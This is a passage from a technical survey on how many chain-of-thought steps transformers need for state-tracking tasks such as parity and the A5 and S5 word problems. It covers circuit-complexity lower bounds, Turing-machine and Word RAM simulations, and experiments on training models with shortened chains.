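*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives early proofs about chains for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with numbers modulo a prime. It proves that, unless TC0 = NC1, no log-precision transformer of bounded depth and polynomial width can give the answers directly for problems of every size. With a chain, a transformer of fixed size is enough, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. As in the automaton construction,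 attention copies items from earlier text and feedforward networks look up results in tables. Each step of the arithmetic chain carries out one operation and copies down the rest of the expression, so an expression ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many tokens. The Turing-machine simulation in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) avoids this copying by recording only the changes, but each step then has to work out the tape's current contents from the whole record.

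Language models that reason in ordinary prose use many more tokens per step. Lee gave models documents in which five people swap rooms, which is the cup game in another form, and counted the reasoning tokens. The table shows the median for each length, with the number per swap in brackets:

| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,092 (31) | 2,389 (24) |
| 300 | 9,037 (30) | 8,169 (27) |
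| 1,000 | 27,661 (28) | 15,534 (16) |

Sonnet's token total grows almost in proportion to the number of swaps, as it would if the model wrote out each state in a fixed format. Sol used fewer tokens per swap on the longest documents. Both models got all five of those documents right, so Sol's shorter reasoning did not make it less accurate there. The token counts do not show what the models wrote in each step.

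Smaller models can need far more tokens. On a differently worded S5 task, the open model Qwen3.8-27B generated about 230 to 250 tokens per event in lists of 8 to 32 events. He and colleagues gave older Qwen3 models lists of 4 to 16 rotations from A5, and chain of thought improved accuracy only when the models could write up to 512 tokens. Their prompt contained the result of each rotation for all 60 orientations of the object, so every step involved finding the right entry in a long table.

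### Chains as general-purpose computers

The same techniques can also simulate Turing machines. A Turing machine has a finite set of states, like an automaton, but it can also read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, moving by at most one cell per step. Merrill and Sabharwal show in their Theorem 2 that, under the same assumptions as before, a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t generated tokens, plus some more to print the output.

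Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved, rather than a copy of the tape. To read the current cell, one head averages all the moves so far, which gives the current tape position divided by the length of the text. Another head uses the layer-norm hash to find an earlier token with the same tape position and reads the symbol written there. The machine may have visited a cell several times, so the attention scores include a small bonus for later tokens, which makes the head pick the latest visit. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap between neighbouring hashes, or the head might select a more recent visit to the wrong cell.

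In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate a chain of t tokens on an input of length n in roughly n² + t² steps, because each pass looks back over the whole text. So transformers with chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P, those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Chains of logarithmic length add little to what a transformer can solve in a single pass.

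*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable length r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) solve some problems that chains of length r(n) cannot. For example, chains of length n^1.01 solve some problems that chains of length n cannot. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture, but its method works only for chains at least as long as the input, so it does not settle whether transformers can simulate automata in fewer than n steps.

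Transformers with log precision can also simulate any Turing machine using ordinary softmax attention instead of saturated attention, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. That result doesn't limit the length of the chain, so it doesn't guarantee one token per step.

A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a distant cell, so its step count is a poor guide to how long a chain a practical algorithm needs. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on a Word RAM, but can take up to n² log n when a Turing machine simulates the Word RAM. In this construction, the chain is a log of memory writes, each with an address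 and a value in binary. To read a cell, attention finds the latest entry with that address.

A Word RAM program of t steps needs about t log t tokens if it uses only simple operations such as addition and comparison, and about t log² t if it also multiplies or divides. A factor of log t is unavoidable with a fixed vocabulary, because a memory word has about log t bits and each token can hold only a fixed number of them.

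A swap changes only two memory cells, so the number of tokens the memory log needs per swap grows with the logarithm of the problem size instead of with the number of objects, m. Spelling out the whole row takes fewer tokens for five cups, but the memory log would be much shorter for thousands of objects.

The three constructions make different demands on the transformer:

| Construction | What it simulates | Tokens needed | Precision | Vector size |
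|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | t steps of a Turing machine | t | grows with log(n + t) | fixed |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | a circuit of T gates | T | constant | grows with log n |
| Li, Svete and colleagues | t steps of a Word RAM | t log t to t log² t | constant | grows with log²(n + t) |

Li, Svete and colleagues also give two versions with fixed-size vectors and log precision. In one, the model passes a hidden vector to the next step along with each token. The other adds a recurrent layer, which carries a running summary from one position to the next. Whether a plain transformer with fixed-size vectors could simulate a Word RAM as efficiently is an open problem. The difficulty is converting between the binary digits in the text and the hashes inside the model.

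## Must the number of steps grow in proportion to the input?

One step per symbol is enough for any finite automaton. Every update can change the final state, so a model must account for every symbol, but this does not prove that it needs a separate step for each one, and researchers have had to find other arguments. Their results range from weak lower bounds for fairly realistic transformers, which rest on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, to a linear lower bound that needs no conjecture but holds only for hard attention, an idealisation in which each attention head reads exactly one position.

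### Why n symbols don't need n steps

The AND of n bits is 1 if every bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all the other bits are 1, the remaining bit determines the answer, so any bit can matter. A Turing machine needs about n steps to compute AND because it reads one cell at a time. A transformer needs no chain of thought, as Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. One attention head gives every 0 a higher score than every 1, so it attends to a 0 if the input contains one and to a 1 otherwise. The bit it attends to is the answer.

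That head reads a single position, but which position it reads depends on all n bits, because a layer compares all the positions at once. The fact that each head reads only one symbol per pass therefore doesn't prove that n symbols take a number of passes proportional to n. Proving a lower bound on the number of steps requires showing that this kind of parallel work can't solve the particular problem in fewer steps.

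### A fixed number of steps

Suppose a model always writes the same number of tokens, say twenty, however long the list is. He and colleagues call such a procedure a constant-pass pipeline. It has a fixed number of stages, and each stage either runs the model once or applies another constant-depth operation to the input and the earlier outputs. They prove a lemma that every such pipeline has a family of TC0 circuits that gives the same answers with the same probabilities.

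The proof replaces each run of the model with a circuit that does three things:

1. It copies the input and the earlier outputs into the layout that the model reads.
2. It carries out the forward pass, which is in TC0 at log precision.
3. It samples the next token, by adding up the probabilities in the vocabulary and comparing the sums with a random number.

Stacking a fixed number of these circuits still gives constant depth. A thirty-layer model that writes twenty tokens and then answers runs 21 times, for a total of 630 sequential layers, regardless of the list's length.

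So if TC0 ≠ NC1, Barrington's theorem implies that the number of steps must grow without bound as the cup game gets longer. The converse also holds, at least for wide networks. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that log-precision transformers without a chain solve exactly the problems in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with n. If TC0 equalled NC1, such a model could play the cup game at any length without writing anything. Proving that these transformers need even one written step for S5 would therefore also prove that TC0 ≠ NC1.

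The conjecture remains unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that nobody had even ruled out that TC0 equals the seemingly much larger class P.

The argument has a second, smaller gap, in the claim that one pass stays in TC0. Attention adds up n numbers, and the usual proof assumes that the model computes the sum exactly and rounds only at the end. Real hardware rounds as it goes. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that adding numbers one at a time, with rounding after each addition, is itself a state-tracking problem, in which the running total is the state and the next number is the symbol. They show that this automaton is easy because adding the same number to two totals never reverses their order, and they use this to prove that a pass at constant precision stays in AC0. A different argument keeps the pass in TC0 at log precision for fixed-point numbers. They leave open whether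 it stays in TC0 for log-precision floating-point numbers with rounding after every addition.

### No better than guessing

The conjecture by itself implies only that constant-depth circuits fail on some lists. A model with a fixed number of steps might still be right on 99.9% of them. For A5 this cannot happen. If TC0 ≠ NC1, He and colleagues show, a fixed number of passes finds the product of n random elements of A5 with probability at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ, for every constant k, once n is large enough. Guessing already gives 1/60. (To get the bound for all large n, they assume that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. From the conjecture in its usual form, the bound follows for infinitely many lengths.)

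The bound follows from a theorem that Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved in 2013. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a TC0 circuit can distinguish a random list of A5 elements from a random list with a prescribed product by at most a negligible margin. Suppose a circuit finds the product of a random list with probability 1/60 + δ. For each element α, consider how often the circuit outputs α on lists whose product is α, and how often it does so on all lists. Summed over the 60 elements, the first frequencies total 1 + 60δ and the second total at most 1. The gap is therefore at least δ for some α, and checking whether the circuit outputs that α distinguishes the two kinds of list by at least δ. By the theorem, δ must be negligible.

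Random lists of group elements are as hard to multiply as the hardest lists, because any list can be turned into a random one whose product reveals the original product. The four swaps of the cup game make the two-element list 52143, 43215. Suppose we multiply a random element, say 23145, onto the end of the first entry and its inverse, 31245, onto the front of the second. The list becomes 53241, 24315, but its product is still 53412 because the inserted elements cancel. Multiplying one more random element onto each end of the list makes the list uniformly random. This changes the product, but in a way that is easy to undo. A circuit that does well on random lists can therefore help with any list, by working on many randomized copies of it.

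If the circuit is right only slightly more often than 1 time in 60, a majority vote among the copies can fail, because some wrong answer may be more common than the right one. He and colleagues avoid this problem in their own proof. Because of the disguise, the error (the element that separates the circuit's answer from the true product) has the same distribution for every list. A new constant-depth circuit can store that distribution as a table of 60 numbers, collect answers from polynomially many copies, and find the product for which the table best fits the answers. The fit could be ambiguous only if the table were almost uniform, and an entry of 1/60 + δ for "no error" prevents that.

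This last step relies on A5 being simple, meaning that its only normal subgroups are the identity and A5 itself. S5 is not simple, and its table can be flat over the 60 even permutations and zero on the odd ones. A circuit produces such a table if it counts the odd permutations in the list and guesses among the 60 products with the right parity. It is right 1 time in 60, twice as often as blind guessing among all 120. He and colleagues prove that a fixed number of passes can't do noticeably better, again assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

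The bound applies to uniformly random lists. If at most three entries differ from the identity, a constant-depth circuit can locate them by counting and then multiply them, so a task in which almost all the moves do nothing is easy. The bound also applies only to lists that are long enough for the given depth and size, because a large enough circuit can store every answer for any single length. It is therefore consistent with He and colleagues' eight-layer models succeeding on lists of 64 elements without a chain.

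### Logarithmic chains

The next possibility is a chain that grows only as fast as log n. Merrill and Sabharwal bounded what a transformer can compute with such a chain by the memory needed to simulate it. A Turing machine can store the t tokens written so far, run the next forward pass in logarithmic memory, write down the new token and clear the memory used for the pass. This takes memory proportional to t + log n, so a transformer with a chain of logarithmic length can solve only problems in L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory.

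This probably excludes tasks such as finding a path in a directed graph, but it cannot exclude a finite automaton. An automaton needs to store only its current state, so tracking the five cups takes the same few bits whether there are four swaps or four million. All of NC1 is also contained in L.

Counting the possible chains gives a much sharper result. With a vocabulary of 120 tokens, one for each arrangement of the cups, a list of n swaps has 120^(log₂n) possible chains of log₂n tokens, or about n^6.9. For 1,024 swaps, that is about 6 × 10²⁰ chains. No real computer could go through them all, but the number is polynomial in n, since doubling the list only multiplies it by 120.

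A constant-depth circuit can therefore contain a separate part for every possible chain. Each part checks every token of its chain by running one forward pass on the input and the chain's earlier tokens and comparing the result with the token. All the checks run in parallel. Only the chain that the model would write passes all of them, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. The circuit's depth is that of one forward pass plus a few gates.

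Li, Liu and colleagues state this argument for both constant and log precision, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the conclusion among the main results of the field. With a fixed vocabulary, a transformer whose chain is proportional to log n can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can already solve. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, a chain that works for S5 at every length must grow faster than any multiple of log n. Merrill and Sabharwal left a strict separation between logarithmic and linear chains to future work, and the counting argument provides one for S5 if the conjecture holds. He and colleagues' theorem on serial rounds shows that the number of rounds can grow as slowly as log n but leaves open whether the number of written tokens can too. Under the same conjecture, the counting argument shows that it cannot. The argument depends on the fixed vocabulary and fails for models that pass a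 long hidden vector from one step to the next.

At constant precision, the same counting gives a stronger result and needs no conjecture. A circuit that imitates a chain of T tokens this way has constant depth, no majority gates, and size exponential in T. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that such a circuit of depth d needs about 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1)) gates to compute parity. The chain must therefore have at least n^(1/(d−1)) tokens, up to a constant factor, which is the tenth root of n when d = 11. The bound also applies to the cup game, because the word problem of S5 contains parity as a special case.

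Counting chains cannot prove a linear bound, though, whatever conjecture one adds. A circuit can split a list of n elements into blocks of n^(1/d), look up each block's product in a table, and repeat this on the resulting products until one is left. This takes d rounds and tables whose size is exponential in n^(1/d). Constant-depth circuits of that size solve the problem, so an argument based on size alone cannot prove that more than about n^(1/d) tokens are needed. Proving a linear bound requires using something about how attention reads the input.

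### A linear bound for hard attention

Amiri and colleagues found such an argument for hard attention. In their model, each head attends to the one position with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The feedforward networks may compute any function, the vectors may have any length, the vocabulary of the chain may be infinite, and each input length may have its own network. Only the number of layers L and the number of heads per layer H must stay below a limit that holds for all input lengths. They prove that, under these conditions, any chain that solves parity has length at least proportional to n.

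The proof uses restrictions, which fix some input symbols to chosen values and leave the others free. It shows that if the chain is short, some restriction fixes the entire chain, including the answer, while leaving some input symbols free. This contradicts the assumption that the transformer computes parity, because flipping a free bit changes the correct answer.

The first part of the proof limits how much of the input each vector can depend on. For one head at one position in the first layer, each position it could attend to has two possible scores, one for a 0 and one for a 1. We can rank these positions by the higher of their two scores. If the top position holds the bit that gives it the higher score, the head attends to it whatever the other bits are. Similarly, if a restriction fixes a position near the top to its higher-scoring bit, the head can't attend to any position ranked lower,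 so only the few positions above it still matter.

A single restriction has to do this for all heads at all positions and leave most of the input free. Amiri and colleagues build on a 2020 lemma by Michael Hahn, which shows that a random restriction works with positive probability, so a suitable one must exist. They apply the lemma once per layer. For any fraction C below 1, this gives a restriction that leaves at least Cn symbols free and makes every vector at an input position, in every layer, depend on at most c free symbols. The bound c depends on C, the number of layers and heads, and the size of the input alphabet, but not on n.

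The second part fixes the chain one token at a time. Suppose that the restriction already determines all the earlier tokens. The next token depends on what the heads fetch at the current position, so go through the heads in order, layer by layer:

1. Over all inputs that are still possible, find the position that can reach the highest score for this head.
2. If it belongs to the chain, its vector no longer varies, and the head is certain to attend to it.
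3. If it belongs to the input, its vector depends on at most c free symbols. Fix these to the values that produce the highest score. The head now attends to this position for every remaining input.

Once this is done for all L × H heads, the next token no longer varies either, and at most c × H × L free symbols have been used up. A chain of M tokens therefore uses up at most c × H × L × M. If M is small compared with n, some symbols are still free at the end, so a correct chain for parity must have at least about Cn/(cHL) tokens.

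The argument does not apply to the AND function, because fixing a single input bit to 0 determines the answer. A transformer can compute AND with a short chain of thought, or none, without contradicting the argument.

The lower bound is linear, but with a tiny constant. Each layer raises the limit from c to c(|Σ|ᶜkH + 1), where |Σ| is the number of distinct input symbols, H is the number of heads and k is another constant. Even with two symbols, one head and k = 1, the limit grows from 1 to 3, then to 27, then to about 3.6 billion after three layers. For a three-layer model, the lower bound is therefore at most one token for every eleven billion input symbols. The bound describes long-run growth and rules out no chain length that anyone would use in practice. For example, it permits one step for every ten or hundred symbols.

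The same method gives linear lower bounds on the number of steps for tasks unrelated to automata, such as finding the middle digit of a product or the median of a list. Both tasks are in TC0, as is parity. The boundary between TC0 and NC1 therefore doesn't separate the problems that need long chains under hard attention from those that don't.

### Which automata need a chain

Amiri and colleagues show that if a circuit family in AC0 can decide whether a finite automaton accepts its input, a hard-attention transformer can do so with no chain. Otherwise, the transformer needs a chain of length proportional to n. No finite automaton requires an intermediate length, such as log n or √n steps.

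The proof that the remaining automata need a linear chain relies on a counting problem contained in each of them. By a theorem of Barrington and colleagues from 1992, an automaton outside AC0 always has two input strings u and v of the same length such that u moves some of the states round a cycle and v leaves those states in place. In the cup game, for example, u can be "swap 1 and 3, then 3 and 5" and v can be "swap 1 and 3, then 1 and 3 again". Playing v leaves the row unchanged. Playing u repeatedly moves cup A from position 1 to 5, then to 3, then back to 1.

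If the list is built only from these two pairs of swaps, A ends up back at position 1 exactly when the number of u's is a multiple of three. As long as one choice between u and v is free, fixing the others doesn't determine that number modulo 3, so the restriction argument applies as it did for parity. A hard-attention transformer therefore needs a number of steps proportional to n to follow a single cup through n swaps, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture.

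Every group with more than one element contains such a cycle, so for hard attention the light switch is as difficult as the cup game. Whether a group is solvable makes no difference.

The automata that avoid this linear growth are those that can't count in this way. Most of them are star-free, which means that no input string moves two or more states round in a cycle. One example is a variable that a program keeps overwriting with constants. Another is the walker in a corridor, because repeating any sequence of moves eventually leaves the walker in the same place after each repetition. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that hard-attention transformers without position information recognise exactly the star-free languages. With position information, they recognise slightly more. For example, a switch that flips on every symbol is not star-free, but its final state depends only on the length of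 the input, which a model can read from the position of the last symbol.

The table compares these results with those for log-precision transformers whose heads can average over many positions. "Upper" is a number of steps that is enough for every input length, and "lower" is the best lower bound on the number a model needs.

| Kind of automaton | Hard attention | Log precision, with averaging |
|---|---|---|
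| Star-free (overwritten variable, corridor) | no steps needed | no steps needed |
| Solvable group (light switch, A4 × Z5) | lower: proportional to n, proved; upper: one per symbol | no steps needed |
| Non-solvable group (A5, S5) | lower: proportional to n, proved; upper: one per symbol | lower: more than any multiple of log n, if TC0 ≠ NC1, and nothing without the conjecture; upper: one per symbol, or slightly fewer with very wide networks |

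### How much of this carries over to real transformers

Amiri and colleagues name two limitations. The first is that their bound describes the worst case. At each sufficiently large input length, a model that is right on all inputs needs a long chain for some of them. The bound may not apply to a model that is right on most inputs or that writes a long chain only occasionally. Håstad's later work on parity covers random inputs, but only for single passes and short chains. No one has yet proved a linear bound for random inputs.

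The other limitation is that the bound assumes hard attention. Real attention can average, and a model that averages at log precision can compute the parity of a list in a single layer. The linear bound for parity is therefore false for such models, at least as a claim about which weights exist.

Amiri and colleagues reply that such weights are hard to find by training, citing average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, and average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of the same length. For parity, it equals the input length n. For functions in AC0, it grows no faster than a power of log n. Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that a transformer can represent a function whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to n only with weights so finely tuned that small changes spoil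 the result, so training tends to miss them on long inputs. The automata whose average sensitivity grows this way are exactly those outside AC0, the same ones that need a linear chain under hard attention. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, ordinary softmax transformers failed on parity without a chain, and also on multiplication, median and graph search.

The training signal seems to matter a great deal. He and colleagues gave four-layer models without a chain the correct parity as a target at every position, and 15 of 18 runs learned the task. Parity's sensitivity is the same whichever targets the model gets, so it does not prevent learning at the lengths in this experiment. It may still do so on the much longer inputs that the theory addresses.

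Amiri and colleagues therefore ask whether any of their high-sensitivity tasks has a chain that grows more slowly than n, that some formal model of transformers other than hard attention can express, and that a model can learn in practice. Parity easily meets the first two conditions, since a model that averages needs no chain, so the remaining question is whether a model can learn such a solution. The researchers suggest that a negative answer to their question would mean that transformers need tools or changes to their architecture even for many problems in TC0.

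For A5 and S5, the first two conditions are already difficult. He et al. conjecture that any log-precision transformer whose accuracy on A5 approaches 1 needs at least on the order of n/log n steps. This is slightly too strong for networks whose width may grow polynomially with n. Such a network can multiply (log n)² elements in one pass, using two rounds of table lookups for products of about log n elements, so on the order of n/(log n)² steps are enough. That is only a factor of log n below the conjectured bound, and the proved lower bound is far smaller. Even if TC0 ≠ NC1, nobody has ruled out a method that solves S5 in √n steps. Proving a linear bound for log-precision transformers would require proving the conjecture and then closing the gap between n/log n and n.

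## Can the same answer be reached with fewer written steps?

The lower bounds allow far fewer than one step per symbol. In theory, a model can save steps by applying several updates in each pass or by ignoring updates that don't affect the answer. So far, trained models have saved many fewer steps than the theory allows.

### Several updates per pass

In the cup game, a model could write only every second row, giving 52143 after the second swap and 53412 after the fourth. In general, a chain that records only every k-th running product has n/k steps, rounded up. Each pass must then apply k updates to the last written state.

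One way to do this is to enlarge the lookup table. For k updates, it needs an entry for every state followed by every possible run of k symbols, which makes |Q| × |Σ|ᵏ entries:

| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Five cups, following cup A | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Five cups, whole row | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |
| A5 | 3,600 | 216,000 | 12,960,000 | 777,600,000 |

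A small network could store any of the light-switch tables, but the A5 table is already impractical at k = 3.

Extra layers can replace a large table. While the model reads the input, the associative scan can multiply neighbouring elements, so that after three layers each position holds the product of the last eight. The fourth layer then fetches the right block and applies it to the last written state. For A5, each layer needs only the table of 3,600 pairs. A four-layer model could therefore write every eighth product and use an eighth of the steps. This figure is derived from the scan, not taken from a published result, and it assumes that the model can also find its place in the list within the first three layers.

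### Blocks that grow with the list

A network of fixed size has a fixed k, so its number of steps is still proportional to n. If the network may get wider as the lists get longer, k can grow too. No source states the general construction, but it uses only standard parts:

1. An attention head spreads its weight evenly over a block of b neighbouring positions. Each position stores its element in a different part of the vector, depending on its place in the block, so the average preserves all b elements and their order.
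2. The feedforward network looks up their product in a table with |G|ᵇ entries, where |G| is the number of elements in the group.
3. The next layer does the same with b of these products, which gives the product of b² elements. After d layers, each block covers bᵈ elements.

If b is proportional to log n, then |G|ᵇ is a fixed power of n, so the network's size stays polynomial. Each pass can handle on the order of (log n)ᵈ elements, so the chain needs about n/(log n)ᵈ steps. Here d can be any constant, however large. With d = 2, the chain is slightly shorter than He and colleagues' conjecture allows.

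The saving grows too slowly to matter at realistic lengths. For a product of a million elements of A5, a table with at most a million entries covers only three elements, so two layers cover nine and three layers cover 27. The scan covers eight elements in three layers, with tables sixty times smaller.

These results are consistent with the linear lower bound for hard attention. That setting doesn't limit the size of tables, but each head copies the vector of only one position. A layer with H heads can combine a position's own partial product with at most H others, so this method covers at most (H + 1)ᴸ elements in L layers. If H and L are fixed, that limit is constant, and the number of steps is still linear in n. Blocks of log n elements need heads that average over many positions, which hard attention doesn't allow.

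### Trees save time but not text

Multiplying the swaps in pairs finished the cup game in two rounds instead of four, but it doesn't reduce the number of products the model has to write. Each product of a items replaces them with one, which shortens the list by a − 1. Reducing n items to one therefore takes (n − 1)/(a − 1) products, whatever the order. For 1,024 elements, that is 1,023 products when multiplying in pairs and 341 when multiplying in fours. The order affects only the number of rounds. Multiplying in fours takes five rounds in a tree, and 341 if each product builds on the last.

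Fewer rounds are useful when several models can work at the same time. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied teams of identical transformers, or agents, each of which receives one stretch of the list. Each agent multiplies its own stretch one element at a time. The agents then combine their results in pairs, and each message between them is a single token. For 1,024 elements, the arithmetic works out like this:

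| Agents | Products written in total | Serial rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 0 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 36 | 31 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 1,023 |

With 32 agents, each needs 31 rounds to multiply its own 32 elements, and combining the 32 results takes five more rounds. In general, w agents multiplying n elements need a number of rounds proportional to n/w + log w.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that, under hard attention, a team of agents can't write much less text in total than a single agent, however the team is organised. A single agent can imitate the team by playing each member in turn, writing the same amount of text up to a constant factor. If a team could solve parity with far fewer than n tokens in total, a single agent could too, which the linear lower bound rules out. This also limits the speed-up, because w agents that each write one token per round need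 at least about n/w rounds to write about n tokens. For any group with more than one element, the number of messages must also grow in proportion to the number of agents.

Sampling many short chains and taking the most common answer doesn't help much. Suppose each agent reads the whole list, writes a chain of length proportional to log n, and votes on the parity. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that the number of agents must then grow exponentially in some power of n. A tree of agents needs only n of them and about log n rounds.

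They also tried these schemes on parity with two of Meta's language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tree was more accurate than both voting and a scheme in which all the workers report to one manager, especially on long lists. The number of tokens along the longest path mostly fell as the agents communicated more, as the theory predicts. It rose slightly at the highest levels of communication because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure. In practice, each level of the tree adds some tokens beyond those needed to write the product.

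A single model that generates one token at a time doesn't get this speed-up, and the tree requires it to retrieve earlier products that are further apart in the text.

### Following only one cup

Some questions can be answered without tracking the whole state. If the question is only where cup A ends up, the model can skip every swap that leaves A where it is, so two steps are enough in the four-swap example.

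On a random list, the reduction in steps depends on how often a swap moves A. Among m objects there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and m − 1 of them include A's current position, so a random swap moves A with probability 2/m. Over n random swaps, A moves about 2n/m times. For 1,000 swaps, that is about 400 moves with five cups and about 38 with a pack of 52 cards. Each step is also shorter, because it records one position instead of the whole row.

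In each pass, the model has to find the next swap that involves A's current position. Attention can do this by picking the earliest matching swap after the last one used. A's position alone does not identify the last swap used, so each step should also record that swap's number.

The number of steps saved depends on the list. If every swap moves cup A, the chain has n steps again. The method is therefore consistent with the hard-attention bound, which applies to the worst list of each length and covers the task of following a single cup. Even on random lists, the expected number of moves, 2n/m, is proportional to n if the number of cups is fixed. The saving is much larger if the number of objects grows with the list. In 1,000 random swaps of 1,000 objects, a given object moves only about twice on average, and a few layers could follow it without any chain.

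Repetition in the list can also reduce the number of steps. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* includes a version of the five-object task in which each swap has a 90% chance of repeating the one before. Two identical swaps in a row cancel out, so a run of identical swaps has the same effect as one swap if its length is odd, and no effect if its length is even. A chain could therefore write one state per run, using about a tenth as many steps. The paper's chains still take one step per swap, but one version shortens each step by recording only the variables that changed, each with its old and new object. A swap then adds two entries instead of the whole list of five.

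### Leaving out steps in training

Amiri and colleagues tested shorter chains on parity, with lists of up to 500 bits. They trained a separate GPT-2-style model, with two layers and two attention heads per layer, for each combination of list length and chain length. The full chain gave the parity after every bit, and the shorter ones gave it only after every k-th bit. In results averaged over three runs, the models succeeded at all lengths as long as k was no more than about 3.

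The size of the table can't explain why the models stopped there, because k = 4 needs only 32 entries. In principle, even hard attention allows more bits per step. In the first layer, an input position can collect its own bit and those of two neighbours. In the second, the last position of the chain can collect two such groups, for six bits per step. The trained models managed about half of that. The difficulty may be picking out exactly the right bits, since a single wrong or missing bit reverses the answer.

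Amiri and colleagues ran the same test on the median of a list of up to 99 numbers. The full chain, which lists the lower half of the numbers in ascending order, always worked, but some runs failed even with k = 2. A skipped step is harder to make up for here because finding the number two places ahead in sorted order requires comparisons with the whole list, whereas the parity two steps ahead depends on the last parity and two bits.

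He and colleagues ran the experiment on A5 with four-layer models and lists of 16 to 128 elements. They tried every power of two from 1 to n as the chain length T, with three random seeds each. Only the models with T = n solved the task, with an accuracy of 1.000. The others stayed at the guessing rate of 1 in 60, even those that skipped only every second product.

He and colleagues take this to show that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. The experiment can't show that, because models with n/2 steps failed just as badly, and n/2 also grows with the input. Their theorems don't predict this failure, since they rule out only chains that build on themselves for a fixed number of rounds. By the count above, a four-layer model has enough layers to write every eighth product. Their results support this, because their four-layer models without a chain could track about 30 elements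 in a single pass. The models with shortened chains had enough capacity for k = 2, but training didn't find the solution.

Final accuracy also doesn't measure partial progress. In a group, an early mistake almost always makes the final answer wrong. A model that got 95% of its steps right would complete a chain of 64 steps without error only about 4% of the time. However, compounding errors don't explain the results on the shortest lists. With n = 16 and k = 2 there are eight steps, and 95% accuracy per step would give about 66% on the whole chain.

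### Skipping states at random

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, also worked with A5, but they trained GPT-2-style models on chains from which they dropped each state except the last with a certain probability. After reading one state, a model might therefore have to predict the next one or a later one.

They then gave the model a list and the states up to qᵢ₋₁, and trained a linear classifier to read later states from the vector at the last position. The classifier could read qᵢ, qᵢ₊₁ and qᵢ₊₂, so the model had worked out up to three updates in a single pass. The later states became readable only in deeper layers.

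The model could produce this order by computing the states one after another in successive layers, or by jumping directly to qᵢ₊₁ with a larger table. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues suppressed qᵢ inside the model and tested whether qᵢ₊₁ was still readable. At every skipping probability they tried, qᵢ₊₁ almost disappeared. The model therefore seems to compute the skipped state qᵢ without writing it, then use it to compute qᵢ₊₁.

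It makes sense that this kind of training leads a model to hold several states at once. If each state is absent with probability one half, the next written state is qᵢ half of the time, qᵢ₊₁ a quarter of the time and qᵢ₊₂ an eighth of the time. The best prediction assigns probability to all of them, so the model has to compute each one. States further ahead are too rarely the next one written to matter much.

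The experiment measures what the model can compute in one pass, so it doesn't show how short a chain the model can write and still be right. A chain with random gaps also has a problem that didn't arise in the probing, where every earlier state was supplied. If a model writes every state, or every k-th one, it can work out its place in the list by counting the states written so far. With random gaps, the count no longer determines which element comes next. The model could write each element's number next to its state, but that would use extra tokens.

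### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Amiri and colleagues | He and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | parity | A5 | A5 |
| Layers | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| States written | every k-th | every k-th | random selection |
| Cases to distinguish for two updates | 8 | 216,000 | 216,000 |
| Measurement | final answer | final answer | states readable inside the model |
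| Result | works up to k of about 3 | fails from k = 2 | up to two states beyond the next one |

The amount of training doesn't explain much. Amiri and colleagues trained each model on about 1.9 million lists, while He and colleagues used 1.5 million when the lists had up to 32 elements and 2.6 million when they had 64 or 128.

Group size matters more. Parity with k = 3 has only 16 combinations of the last state and three bits, and each appears many times in training. A5 with k = 2 has 216,000, and each appeared about fifty times when He and colleagues trained models on lists of 16 elements. With k = 4, A5 has 778 million combinations, and most never appeared in training. A model can't memorise results for combinations it hasn't seen, so it has to compute the update in stages.

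Training on every second product does little to help the model find those stages. Knowing two of the three factors doesn't narrow down the product, since the third can turn it into any of the 60 elements. A partial solution therefore doesn't lower the model's loss, and the training data never contain the intermediate state it would need to compute.

With random skipping, the model often has to predict the next state. It can learn the table of 3,600 pairs from these cases and reuse it in later layers, which is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found inside the network. In the work of He and colleagues, models without a chain got similar help from running-product targets and also learned to combine many elements in one pass.

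The most likely explanation is that models can learn to skip steps if their training also includes the short steps. Depth may contribute too, since Zhang and colleagues' models had three times as many layers as He and colleagues'. No single experiment separates these factors. Researchers could test this directly by training one of the four-layer A5 models on the full chain first and then removing a growing share of the states.

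### Shortening the chains of language models

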